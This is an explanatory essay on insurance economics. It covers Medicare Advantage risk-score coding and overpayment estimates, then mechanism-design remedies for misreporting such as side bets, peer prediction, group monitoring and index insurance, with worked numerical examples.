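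MedPAC estimates how much less private plans' members cost than their scores predict by studying people who switched from traditional Medicare. It compares their costs before the switch with what their scores predicted, then estimates how the gap changes in later years and extends the result to other members. In 2023, members would have cost traditional Medicare 91% of the predicted amount, so payments were about 10% too high (1/0.91 = 1.10). Private insurers' records can't affect this estimate, because the comparison uses traditional Medicare's data.

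The weakest step is extending the analysis to people who joined Medicare Advantage as soon as they became eligible and so have no history in traditional Medicare. Two recent studies followed such people from their previous insurance, and MedPAC calculates from the studies' results that selection was even stronger in this group.

More detailed scores don't necessarily solve the problem. Braverman and Chassang (2016), in *Data-Driven Incentive Alignment in Capitation Schemes*, cite Brown and colleagues' finding that selection cost the government more after CMS added information to the formula. They also note that Newhouse and colleagues think the cost of selection may be overstated.

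### Measuring the extra diagnoses

Private insurers' members might have higher scores because they are sicker or because their insurers record more illness. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton separated the two explanations by looking at average scores across whole counties. When people switch to private insurers, the average in each program may change, but the county's average stays the same unless switching changes someone's score. If the county's average rises as more people switch, insurers must be recording more illness in the same population. According to MedPAC's summary, they estimated that scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after joining and about 2% faster in the second.

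MedPAC's own measure of this difference, which it calls *coding intensity*, compares two ratios. For members with a year of diagnoses behind them, the average score in 2024 was 1.186 in Medicare Advantage and 1.028 for comparable groups in traditional Medicare. Scores that use only age, sex, nursing-home residence and eligibility for Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, were almost the same, at 1.004 and 1.005. Coding intensity is therefore

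(1.186/1.028) ÷ (1.004/1.005) = 1.154,

or 15.4%. New members' scores don't depend on diagnoses, and including them and people with kidney failure brings the figure down to about 14%.

This method assumes that people with the same demographic characteristics are equally ill on average in both programs. If private insurers' members were sicker, the method would count some of their illness as extra recording. When MedPAC added race and the original reason for joining Medicare, such as disability, the estimates changed by less than one percentage point.

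Evidence from outside the payment records also suggests that much of the difference isn't real illness. Oseran and colleagues found in laboratory data that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, though diabetes was. In the payment data, insurers report obesity 96% more often. Meyers and colleagues followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices, which often have a financial stake in the scores. The scores rose 25% within two years, but the patients didn't use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions didn't rise.

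### The figures for 2026

MedPAC projects that extra recording makes Medicare Advantage scores 10.3% too high in 2026. By law, CMS must reduce them by at least 5.9%, and it has never gone further than the law requires. For someone who would score 1 in traditional Medicare, this gives

1.103 × (1 − 0.059) = 1.038,

so scores remain about 4% too high. Subtracting 5.9 from 10.3 would give 4.4, but the cut applies to the inflated score. To remove the whole excess, CMS would need a cut of 0.103/1.103, or 9.3%.

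The table shows how MedPAC gets from these estimates to the total overpayment, relative to what the same people would cost in traditional Medicare.

| | Difference | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection and coding | −1% | −3 |
| Favorable selection | +11% | +57 |
| Coding, after the 5.9% cut | +4% | +22 |
| Total | +14% | +76 |

Most of the excess would therefore remain even if every insurer recorded diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare does. Insurers spend much of the $76 billion on extra benefits such as dental care, so it isn't all profit. But taxpayers and everyone in Medicare help pay the $76 billion, and MedPAC estimates that it adds about $175 a year to each person's premium.

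### Thorough records, inflated records and fraud

KFF points out that higher coding isn't necessarily fraud. Doctors in traditional Medicare mostly earn the same whether or not they list every condition, so they leave some out. An insurer that records these conditions may be truthful and still be overpaid.

To see why, suppose that 80 of 100 people cost $10,000 each and the other 20 have a disease that raises their cost to $15,000. Traditional Medicare records the disease in only 10 of the 20. The other 10 raise the average cost of people without the diagnosis to $10,556, so the formula pays $10,556 for everyone and another $4,444 for each recorded case. With 10 recorded cases, this adds up to the correct total of $1.1 million. An insurer with identical members that correctly records all 20 cases receives 4% more.

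Inflated recording means reporting conditions that a patient doesn't have, no longer has, or has only in a milder form. Insurers often send someone to a member's home to assess their health, and the assessment may rely on what the patient says. In 2022, 5.7 million of the diagnoses that raise payments came only from these assessments and similar ones at annual checkups, and nobody treated the patient for the condition that year. Some of these people were surely ill, but insurers received the higher payments whether or not anyone treated them.

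Fraud requires the insurer to know that a diagnosis is false. Several lawsuits allege that insurers searched medical records for diagnoses they hadn't reported, but didn't withdraw reported ones they knew had no support. Government auditors checked diagnoses they expected to be wrong and found that 70% lacked support in the medical record. For acute stroke, the figure was 96%, usually because the patient had had a stroke in the past. Because the auditors selected suspicious cases, these rates don't apply to diagnoses in general, and an unsupported diagnosis may be an honest mistake.

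Audits can't remove the effect of thorough recording, because the diagnoses it adds are true. They have also recovered little money from false diagnoses. CMS reclaimed only $13.7 million from 37 contracts after auditing data for 2007, because it counted just the errors in its samples. An insurer that has to repay only the money tied to errors auditors find loses little by reporting false diagnoses. In 2023, CMS issued a rule that would let it apply a sample's error rate to a whole contract, but a court struck the rule down in September 2025 and CMS gave notice of appeal.

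### The industry's objections

In an analysis commissioned by AHIP, the insurers' trade association, the consulting firm Wakely questions the baseline for these comparisons. Medicare Advantage members must have both hospital and medical cover, but CMS's figures for traditional Medicare include people with hospital cover only. MedPAC replies that Wakely's raw comparison does not account for other differences, such as where people live. When MedPAC left out people with hospital cover only, its baseline changed by no more than one percentage point in any year from 2016 to 2023, apart from the pandemic years 2020 and 2021.

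A 2025 report by the data company Inovalon found that people who chose Medicare Advantage were already sicker before they joined Medicare. If so, some of what MedPAC counts as extra recording would be real illness. MedPAC responds that other work by Inovalon researchers found the opposite, with risk scores 10% lower among people who went on to join Medicare Advantage. A peer-reviewed study also found that new Medicare Advantage members were 30% less likely to die in their first year than similar people in traditional Medicare.

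Another Wakely report for AHIP valued the cap on members' out-of-pocket costs, which traditional Medicare lacks, at 2.8%, but insurers valued it in their own bids at about 1% of payments. MedPAC notes that Wakely didn't account for the supplementary insurance that most people in traditional Medicare have.

These replies are persuasive about the direction of the errors but less so about their exact size. In March 2025, MedPAC projected that coding intensity would be about 16% that year. A year later, with new data, it lowered the figure to about 12%.

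### A uniform cut and a revised formula

The 5.9% cut applies to every insurer, whatever its records are like. The table shows what happens to members who would score 1 in traditional Medicare.

| Extra recording by the insurer | Score after a 5.9% cut | Score after a 9.3% cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 10.3% | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.13 | 1.09 |

An insurer has to inflate its scores by 6.3% to offset the current cut. A larger cut would correct payments on average but underpay accurate insurers even more. In 2024, about half of insurers, with 16% of members, recorded so little extra illness that the cut left them underpaid. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

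Higher risk scores affect competition because insurers use part of the extra money to attract customers. MedPAC gives an example of two insurers that can each cover the same people for $900 per person a month. One gives them an average risk score of 0.97 and the other 1.03. The first receives $15 a month per member for extra benefits and the second receives $52, although the second is no more efficient.

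CMS has also revised the scoring formula. It began phasing in the new version, V28, in 2024 and has used it for all ordinary payments since the start of 2026. V28 drops some diagnoses that private insurers report unusually often, such as angina, a kind of chest pain. Under V28, CMS pays the same for diabetes with or without complications, because insurers reported complications far more often than traditional Medicare did.

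These changes reduce inflated scores more than a uniform cut would. MedPAC estimates that coding intensity in 2024 was about 18% under the old formula and 9% under V28. The estimate fell by 23 percentage points for the insurers that recorded the most, but hardly changed for those that recorded less than traditional Medicare. The effect also varied among insurers with similar coding intensity. Three at nearly 15% under the old formula were at 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% under V28.

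If the fund pays the same for every kind of diabetes, insurers no longer gain by exaggerating complications. But they receive too little for patients who do have complications, which gives them a reason to avoid those patients. As with insurance claims that people can exaggerate, a payment that depends less on the report gives less reason to misreport but covers less of the real difference in cost.

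Insurers may also learn to find more of the diagnoses that still count toward payment. MedPAC bases its projection for 2026 on a single year of scores under V28 and assumes extra recording will grow as it recently did under the old formula.

From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses that insurers add after reviewing medical records unless they are linked to a visit. CMS expects this to reduce payments by 1.5%. In a letter to the agency, MedPAC (2026) predicted a much smaller effect. It found that 80% of the unlinked reviews matched a visit by the same patient on the same dates, so insurers could add the link. MedPAC would rather exclude all diagnoses that come only from health assessments or reviews of records, use two years of diagnoses to fill gaps in traditional Medicare's data, and then adjust for any remaining difference. That adjustment could be larger for groups of insurers that record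 more diagnoses.

### When one insurer's gain is another's loss

In Medicare Advantage, the government pays for inflated scores. But in the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces for individual health insurance, the transfers are what Braverman and Chassang call "budget-neutral", meaning that whatever one insurer receives comes from the others.

Suppose two insurers each have 100 customers from the running example, half of them high-risk. Each insurer receives the total expected cost of its customers, as reported, minus the average of the two insurers' totals. If both report honestly, neither pays the other. If the first reports 10 low-risk customers as high-risk, its reported costs rise by 225 and the average rises by 112.5, so it collects 112.5 from its rival. If the rival does the same, the transfers cancel and neither insurer gains from the money it spent on records.

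Zero-sum transfers protect the taxpayer, but insurers still gain by inflating their reported costs. With ten equal insurers, one that inflates its costs by 225 gains 202.5, almost as much as the 225 it would gain if the government were paying. Each rival loses 22.5 and has to raise its premiums or inflate its own scores. Medicare Advantage would work in much the same way if CMS reset the uniform cut every year to remove the average excess, because each insurer's extra diagnoses would then reduce the other insurers' payments.

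### Correcting payments with later data

Braverman and Chassang propose adjusting payments after the fact to deal with selection. They argue that finer categories won't solve the problem, because even a fund that knows a great deal about each patient has few past patients of each exact kind. Its estimates will therefore contain errors, and an insurer that knows slightly more can enroll the people the fund overpays for.

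Under their scheme, the fund pays a simple base rate and later adds a correction. Suppose it pays $10,000 for every person with diabetes, and the population contains equal numbers of two kinds, A and B. A private insurer enrolls 75% A and 25% B. New data then show that people in the public program cost $9,000 if they are A and $11,000 if they are B. For each kind, the fund calculates how far the insurer's share differs from the population's, as a proportion: +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. It multiplies this by the difference between that kind's cost and the base rate, and averages over the population:

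½ × 0.5 × (−1,000) + ½ × (−0.5) × 1,000 = −500.

The insurer therefore receives $9,500 per person, the amount its mix of patients would have cost the public program. In practice, the new cost figures will also contain errors. But if the insurer couldn't have used the same data to choose its customers, it can't predict those errors, so on average it gains nothing by selecting.

The public program might understate its costs to pay less. But if the insurer enrolls a representative mix, both shares match the population's, so the correction is zero on average whatever costs the program reports. It is then an equilibrium for the public program to report honestly and for the insurer to enroll a representative mix. For marketplaces without a public program, Braverman and Chassang use rival insurers' reported costs in the same way. In their simple model, this allows a competitor to enter and brings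 prices down to expected cost.

The correction doesn't stop insurers from inflating diagnoses. To prevent this, Braverman and Chassang would base payments on a person's health when they join. For someone who joins with diabetes, the insurer would be paid each year what similar people in traditional Medicare go on to cost, including those who later develop heart failure. Recording heart failure in this member's third year wouldn't change the insurer's payment. If the member returned to traditional Medicare sicker than expected, the insurer would have to compensate the government, so it couldn't profit by neglecting people until they leave.

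The proposal is theoretical, and it requires reliable records of a person's health when they join and leave a plan. People who choose Medicare Advantage as soon as they become eligible have no records in traditional Medicare, so their initial diagnosis would have to come from another source.

A later settlement also has to outweigh the gain from misreporting. In Medicare's separate program for prescription drugs, insurers report their expected costs in advance and share any difference from their actual costs with the government. Kim (2023), in *Risk Corridors in Medicare Part D*, estimates that insurers overstate expected costs by 7.5% because a higher estimate lets them charge higher prices, even though they can expect to pay back 2% of their premium revenue.

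## Paying on neighbours' reports and outside measurements

An insurer can check a member's report against information that the member doesn't control, such as what other members report. Neighbors on the same flood plain probably face similar risks, so a member's claim to be low-risk looks doubtful when a neighbor reports high risk. The insurer can also use an outside measurement such as rainfall, which can replace reports of losses.

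### Side bets that only liars lose

In the earlier two-member pool, the members' types were independent. Suppose instead that half of people are low-risk and that neighbours have the same type 80% of the time. An outside insurer sells each member full cover at the fair premium for the type they report, so a high-risk member saves 22.5 by claiming to be low-risk. To prevent this, the insurer includes in the low-risk policy a side bet on the neighbour's report.

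| | Neighbor reports low risk | Neighbor reports high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the bet | Member receives 7.5 | Member pays 30 |
| Chance, if the member is low-risk | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance, if the member is high-risk | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the neighbour is honest, a low-risk member breaks even on the bet on average, since 0.8 × 7.5 = 0.2 × 30. A high-risk member who claims to be low-risk expects to lose 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 7.5 = 22.5, which cancels the saving from lying. With a slightly larger bet, lying costs more than it saves. If members didn't mind the risk of the bet, the insurer could sell everyone full cover at a fair price without auditing anybody.

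Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, used bets of this kind to show that a seller can take the buyers' entire gain from trade. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, state the requirements in a general form. Let v(t) be what type t gains from taking part, c(t) the list of payments in the contract meant for type t, one for each thing that others might report, and π(t) the probabilities that type t gives to those reports. The designer takes the whole gain if, for every type t and every other type s,

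v(t) − π(t)·c(t) = 0 and v(t) − π(t)·c(s) ≤ 0,

where π·c is the average payment under the probabilities π.

The designer can find such contracts, whatever the gains are, if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Suppose there were also a medium-risk type who thought the neighbour equally likely to report low or high risk. These odds are halfway between those of the other two types, so a bet that breaks even for the medium type can't lose money for both of the others. A type's beliefs are rarely an average of this kind if the neighbour's possible reports are at least as numerous as the types.

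### Why the bets suit insurance badly

People buy insurance because they dislike risk, and the bets add some risk back. Amarante (2003) reports in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* that Robert showed the seller can no longer take the whole gain if buyers are risk-averse or limited in what they can pay. The table shows the smallest fair bet that deters lying when members have square-root utility. The last column shows how much full cover with the bet attached is worth to an honest low-risk member.

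| Chance that neighbors have the same type | Member wins | Member loses | Value to a low-risk member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.3 | 29 | 84.3 |
| 70% | 15.4 | 36 | 83.1 |
| 60% | 33 | 50 | 79.1 |

The bets work well when neighbors are very alike. The partial cover that competing insurers offer is worth 82.5 to low-risk members, and the bets are worth more than that if neighbors have the same type more than about 68% of the time. At 60%, low-risk members would rather stay alone, which is worth 81 to them. If members were risk-neutral and neighbors had the same type 55% of the time, the loser of a bet would lose 124, more than a member owns.

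Neighbours can also collude. If two high-risk neighbours both claim to be low-risk, each pays a premium of 15, wins 7.5 and ends with 92.5 for certain, instead of the 62.5 each would have had by reporting honestly. The insurer loses an average of 30 on each of them. They don't have to trust each other, because a high-risk member who expects the neighbour to claim low risk does best by claiming it too.

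*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies collusion in a group deciding on a public good. Without collusion, even a slight correlation between members' types allows full efficiency. When members can collude, Laffont and Martimort find that the best mechanism loses some efficiency, and that the loss disappears only as the correlation becomes almost perfect.

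The bets also depend on what members believe. A low-risk member who thinks that only 60% of low-risk people have low-risk neighbors expects to lose 7.5 on the original bet. Adding the premium brings the policy's expected cost to 22.5, but no low-risk member would pay more than 19. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) notes that critics of Crémer and McLean's auction object to its assumption that the seller and the buyers all know the exact odds.

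Lopomo and colleagues study a designer who knows only a range of possible beliefs for each type. Full extraction still works if the ranges are narrow enough. But suppose low-risk members might put the chance of a low-risk neighbor anywhere between 45% and 90%, and high-risk members anywhere between 10% and 55%. A low-risk member and a high-risk member might then both believe the chance is 50%, and they would value any given bet the same. No bet can therefore attract all the low-risk members and put off all the high-risk ones. Lopomo and colleagues show that when beliefs overlap enough, the designer can offer only a single contract.

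Neighbors may also learn each other's type before they report, and Laohakunakorn points out that people often have a reason and an opportunity to do so. A high-risk member who knows the neighbor is low-risk can claim to be low-risk and be sure of winning the bet. A low-risk member who knows the neighbor is high-risk would face a total bill of 45 and refuse the policy.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

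*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) applies the same idea to reviews of products and research papers, where nobody can check whether an opinion is honest. In its method, called *peer prediction*, people earn more when their report better predicts someone else's.

Their main example is about a product, but the same numbers can describe a hailstorm. The storm is equally likely to be severe or mild. A severe storm damages 85% of fields and a mild one 45%, and each farmer sees only their own field. A farmer whose field is damaged puts the probability that another farmer's field is damaged at 0.71, and a farmer whose field is undamaged puts it at 0.54. If the organizer paid farmers only for agreeing, both kinds of farmer would report damage, because both think the other's field is more likely damaged than not.

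Instead, the organizer works out what each farmer's report implies about the other's field. It then pays the first farmer 15 + 10 ln(p), where p is the probability of the second farmer's report given the first's.

| First farmer's report | Second farmer reports damage | Second farmer reports no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| No damage | 8.8 | 7.3 |

A farmer with an undamaged field expects 8.1 from an honest report and 7.4 from a false one. If the field is damaged, the figures are 9.0 and 8.4. The farmer therefore does better by reporting honestly in either case, provided that the other farmer is honest too.

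Miller and colleagues show that the organizer can overcome a reviewer's personal interest in the outcome by scaling up the payments, but in insurance this interest is very large. If a report of damage also brought a payout of 75, the organizer would have to multiply the rewards in the table by more than 100. The payment to a farmer who reported damage would then vary by almost 1,000 depending on the other farmer's report. Even a bet designed only to deter false reports of damage would cost an honest farmer about 300 whenever the other field was undamaged.

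Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each person against many others and paying the average, which makes the payment less risky. In the example, a farmer's payment would no longer depend on which neighbour the organizer happened to pick, but farmers would still not know how severe the storm had been. With three or more members, the organizer can also balance its budget by charging each reward to a member whose report doesn't affect that reward. Some members may then expect to lose money and refuse to join.

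Honesty is again only one of several equilibria. If all the farmers report damage whatever they see, each earns a reward of 11.6 and also collects on their insurance. If everyone is honest, the average reward is 8.7.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that if the organizer doesn't know the odds in advance, no scheme can always make honesty more profitable than coordinated relabeling. Suppose all the farmers agree to report "damage" when they have none and "no damage" when they have some. If 35% of fields are damaged, the organizer sees the same pattern of reports as when 65% are damaged and everyone is honest, and so can't tell the two cases apart.

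Kong and Schoenebeck find a scheme in which relabeling pays only as much as honesty, and any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays less. They consider relabeling unnatural and risky because it takes so much coordination. In insurance, however, farmers would gain more from all claiming damage than from relabeling, and their insurance payouts could easily exceed any reward they lost.

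There seems to be no documented case of an insurance pool that has used peer prediction. Kong and Schoenebeck say that such schemes are rarely used anywhere, and cite laboratory experiments in which people didn't always tell the truth. Lehmann (2024), who reviews such methods, adds that most are too complex to explain easily to research subjects, which makes them hard to test.

### Letting neighbors settle small losses

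People who live or work together can often see one another's losses without investigating. In *Reinsuring the Poor*, Clarke (2011) studies how an insurer can use this knowledge by asking each of two neighbours to report both their losses. The insurer audits only if the reports disagree, then rewards whoever was honest and punishes whoever lied. If the neighbours can't make deals with each other, each does best by telling the truth, whatever the other reports. The insurer can therefore offer full cover and never has to audit.

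If they can make deals, they will agree on the most profitable false report and share the money. The insurer must then base its payments only on losses it has audited. Clarke shows that, under certain assumptions about costs, it should let the neighbors share small losses and cover the pair only when their losses are large. For losses x₁ and x₂, the best contract pays the pair

max(0, x₁ − D₁, x₂ − D₂, x₁ + x₂ − D₁₂),

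where D₁ and D₂ are deductibles for each person's loss and D₁₂ is a deductible for the total.

In the running example, suppose an audit costs 10 and the insurer audits every claim. Two low-risk members who buy full cover separately each pay 17 and have 83 left. If they instead split their wealth equally and buy a joint policy that pays 75 only if both have a loss, the insurer needs an average of 0.08 audits rather than 0.4. This arrangement is worth 83.6 to each of them, while an equal split without the policy is worth 83.4.

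Farmers in Mexico have used this structure since 1988. They share losses in local funds, and each fund must buy cover against a large total loss. In 2004, the state reinsurer Agroasemex covered 242 groups with more than 70,000 farmers. Since the start of the scheme, the reinsurer had paid out 57.7% of premiums, below the 75% at which it would have broken even. Shipowners have a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. Thirteen mutual clubs insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against liability and jointly buy reinsurance for very large losses.

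These examples show that group cover can last, but they are weak evidence that the members are honest. Agroasemex's low payouts might reflect honest claims, good harvests or high premiums, and Clarke does not compare what the groups reported with what they lost.

Groups also need members to keep their promises. Many Ethiopian villagers belong to funeral societies, which help pay when someone dies. Deaths are hard to fake, but members must still contribute. Bold and Dercon (2009), in *Contract Design in Insurance Groups*, find that some societies collect money only after a death, while others build up savings from regular premiums. Their calculations suggest that building savings requires stronger enforcement, so less cohesive groups do better without savings.

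### When the index and the loss disagree

Index insurance uses no reports of losses. The policy pays when a measurement such as rainfall, wind speed or average regional yield passes a set level, called the trigger. Monitored driving similarly replaces a customer's answers about mileage with a measurement, but the insurer still has to settle that customer's claims one by one. An index policy pays everyone it covers at once, so it is much cheaper to run.

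The disadvantage is *basis risk*, the risk that the payment won't match the loss. A farmer can lose a crop to insects, or to a dry spell that misses the weather station, and receive no payment. Suppose a farmer has a 20% chance of losing 75 and the index has a 20% chance of triggering a payment, but 30% of losses bring no payment. The table shows the farmer's final wealth with and without 75 of cover at the fair premium of 15.

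| | Chance | Without cover | With index cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, and the policy pays | 14% | 25 | 85 |
| Loss, but no payment | 6% | 25 | 10 |
| No loss, but the policy pays | 6% | 100 | 160 |
| No loss and no payment | 74% | 100 | 85 |

With ordinary insurance, the farmer would have 85 whatever happened. Index cover makes the worst outcome worse, because the farmer can lose the crop and get no payout after paying the premium. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, shows that someone who cares only about the worst outcome will therefore buy no index cover at any price.

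The next table shows how much cover farmers with different levels of relative risk aversion would choose. Square-root utility has a relative risk aversion of 0.5, and higher numbers mean more caution.

| Relative risk aversion | Index cover at the fair premium | Index cover at 1.75 times the fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0 |

At the fair premium, the most cautious farmers buy the least of this policy, although all farmers would buy the full 75 of ordinary insurance at a fair price. When the policy costs more than it pays out on average, farmers who hardly mind risk find it too expensive, and very cautious ones fear paying and getting nothing back, so only those in between buy much.

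No risk-averse person should buy a policy whose average payment after a loss is no more than the premium, because it doesn't help even in the years when they have a loss. In the example, this happens when the premium is at least 3.5 times the fair premium. Clarke made a similar calculation for maize farmers in an unnamed developing country, using 261 records of yields and the payments that real policies would have made. Nobody there should have bought a policy if the premium was more than 1.75 times the expected payout.

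### What farmers bought

In field trials in two Indian states, only 5–10% of households bought rainfall cover, even though a large majority named rainfall as their most important risk. Most buyers took a single policy, which would have protected about 2–5% of their farm income. The most risk-averse households were especially reluctant to buy.

Cole, Giné and colleagues (2013), in *Barriers to Household Risk Management*, used randomized experiments in rural India to find out why. Demand rose when the price fell, but they concluded that most households still wouldn't buy even if the policies paid out as large a share of premiums as US insurance does. They found that lack of trust, ready cash and attention to the product also reduced demand.

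Clarke argues that many households may have been right to refuse. In every case where the researchers had calculated the price of an unsubsidized Indian policy, it was at least 1.75 times the expected payout. Clarke's argument also explains why cautious people bought less, which would be puzzling if the policies were ordinary insurance. But the 1.75 threshold comes from data on another set of policies, and distrust would also put off cautious buyers. Both explanations could be true, and Clarke's calculations don't show how much each one matters.

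A drought in Malawi shows how badly an index can fail. The government had bought cover from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up by the African Union. In 2016, millions of people were short of food and the government declared an emergency, but the policy at first paid nothing. The insurer's model was based on a slower-maturing maize than most farmers had planted, so it greatly underestimated the damage. After a review, the insurer corrected the model and agreed to pay about $8 million.

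One remedy is to add "gap" cover, which pays at least the premium back to anyone who has a loss when the index doesn't trigger a payment. The worst outcome is then no worse than having no insurance, so even the most cautious farmers would buy. In the example, refunding the whole premium in these cases would raise the premium from 15 to about 16. But farmers would again have to report their losses, and checking them would be expensive for an insurer. Clarke suggests leaving this part to local groups, whose members already know who has had a loss.

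### Pools that pay on rainfall

Members could also cover one another's index payments without an insurer. They would then have no losses to report, but would need to know how much they might owe in a bad year. In Kazlauskaite's proposal, members keep part of the cost of their own payments and pool the rest, and each member gets a cap that their bill should stay below in at least 90% of years. With 35 years of past data, the cap is the third-highest bill that this sharing rule would have given the member in those years.

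Kazlauskaite tested this on rainfall records from 1950 to 2024 for 1,120 places in Central Europe, treating each place as a member who is due a payment after a very wet winter. Sharing across the whole region lowered the caps by an average of 27%, and by almost half for the 10% of members with the highest caps. Sharing only with nearby places lowered them by about 10% on average, because neighbours tend to have wet winters in the same years. The rule lets some members' caps rise, within a limit on the total increase.

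The guarantee depends on future years resembling past ones. When Kazlauskaite set the caps using earlier years and tested them on later ones, bills in the region-wide pool stayed below the caps only 74–87% of the time, depending on how many years of data were used to set them. Total losses were about 50% higher in the second half of the period than in the first. Without pooling, members' costs also exceeded their caps more often, so the cause was the changing climate rather than the sharing rule. Kazlauskaite recommends recalculating the caps regularly. The study doesn't examine whether members might try to influence the index.

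### Who can manipulate the index

A farmer can't control the rain but may be able to tamper with the gauge that measures it. Two Colorado ranchers pleaded guilty after a scheme to block or disable rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas, which made the weather look drier and triggered payments from federal rainfall insurance. In 2024, they had to pay a total of about $6.6 million in restitution and settlements.

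With an index based on regional yields, farmers can instead gain by destroying crops on the plots used to measure it. Insurers often measure the yield on a few sample plots and pay everyone in the area according to the average. Suppose the yield on one plot determines whether 100 farmers each receive 75. Destroying a crop worth 75 on that plot would bring the farmers 7,500 in total, enough to compensate its owner many times over. In *Reinsuring the Poor*, Clarke finds that this kind of index can be part of the best contract only if the insurer can tell whether someone has sabotaged the sample plots.

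The temptation to tamper with a report grows when many contracts depend on it, as in Antler's model of bribed appraisers. An insurer can reduce this temptation by using satellites or many separate stations, or by limiting how much cover depends on any one source. In a pool without an insurer, members who expect to pay also have a reason to tamper with the measurement, in the opposite direction.

Whoever calculates the index can also influence payments. African Risk Capacity's correction helped Malawi, but an insurer that can revise its model after a drought has to judge when a revision is justified. Its customers then have a reason to argue that their losses were worse than the index showed.
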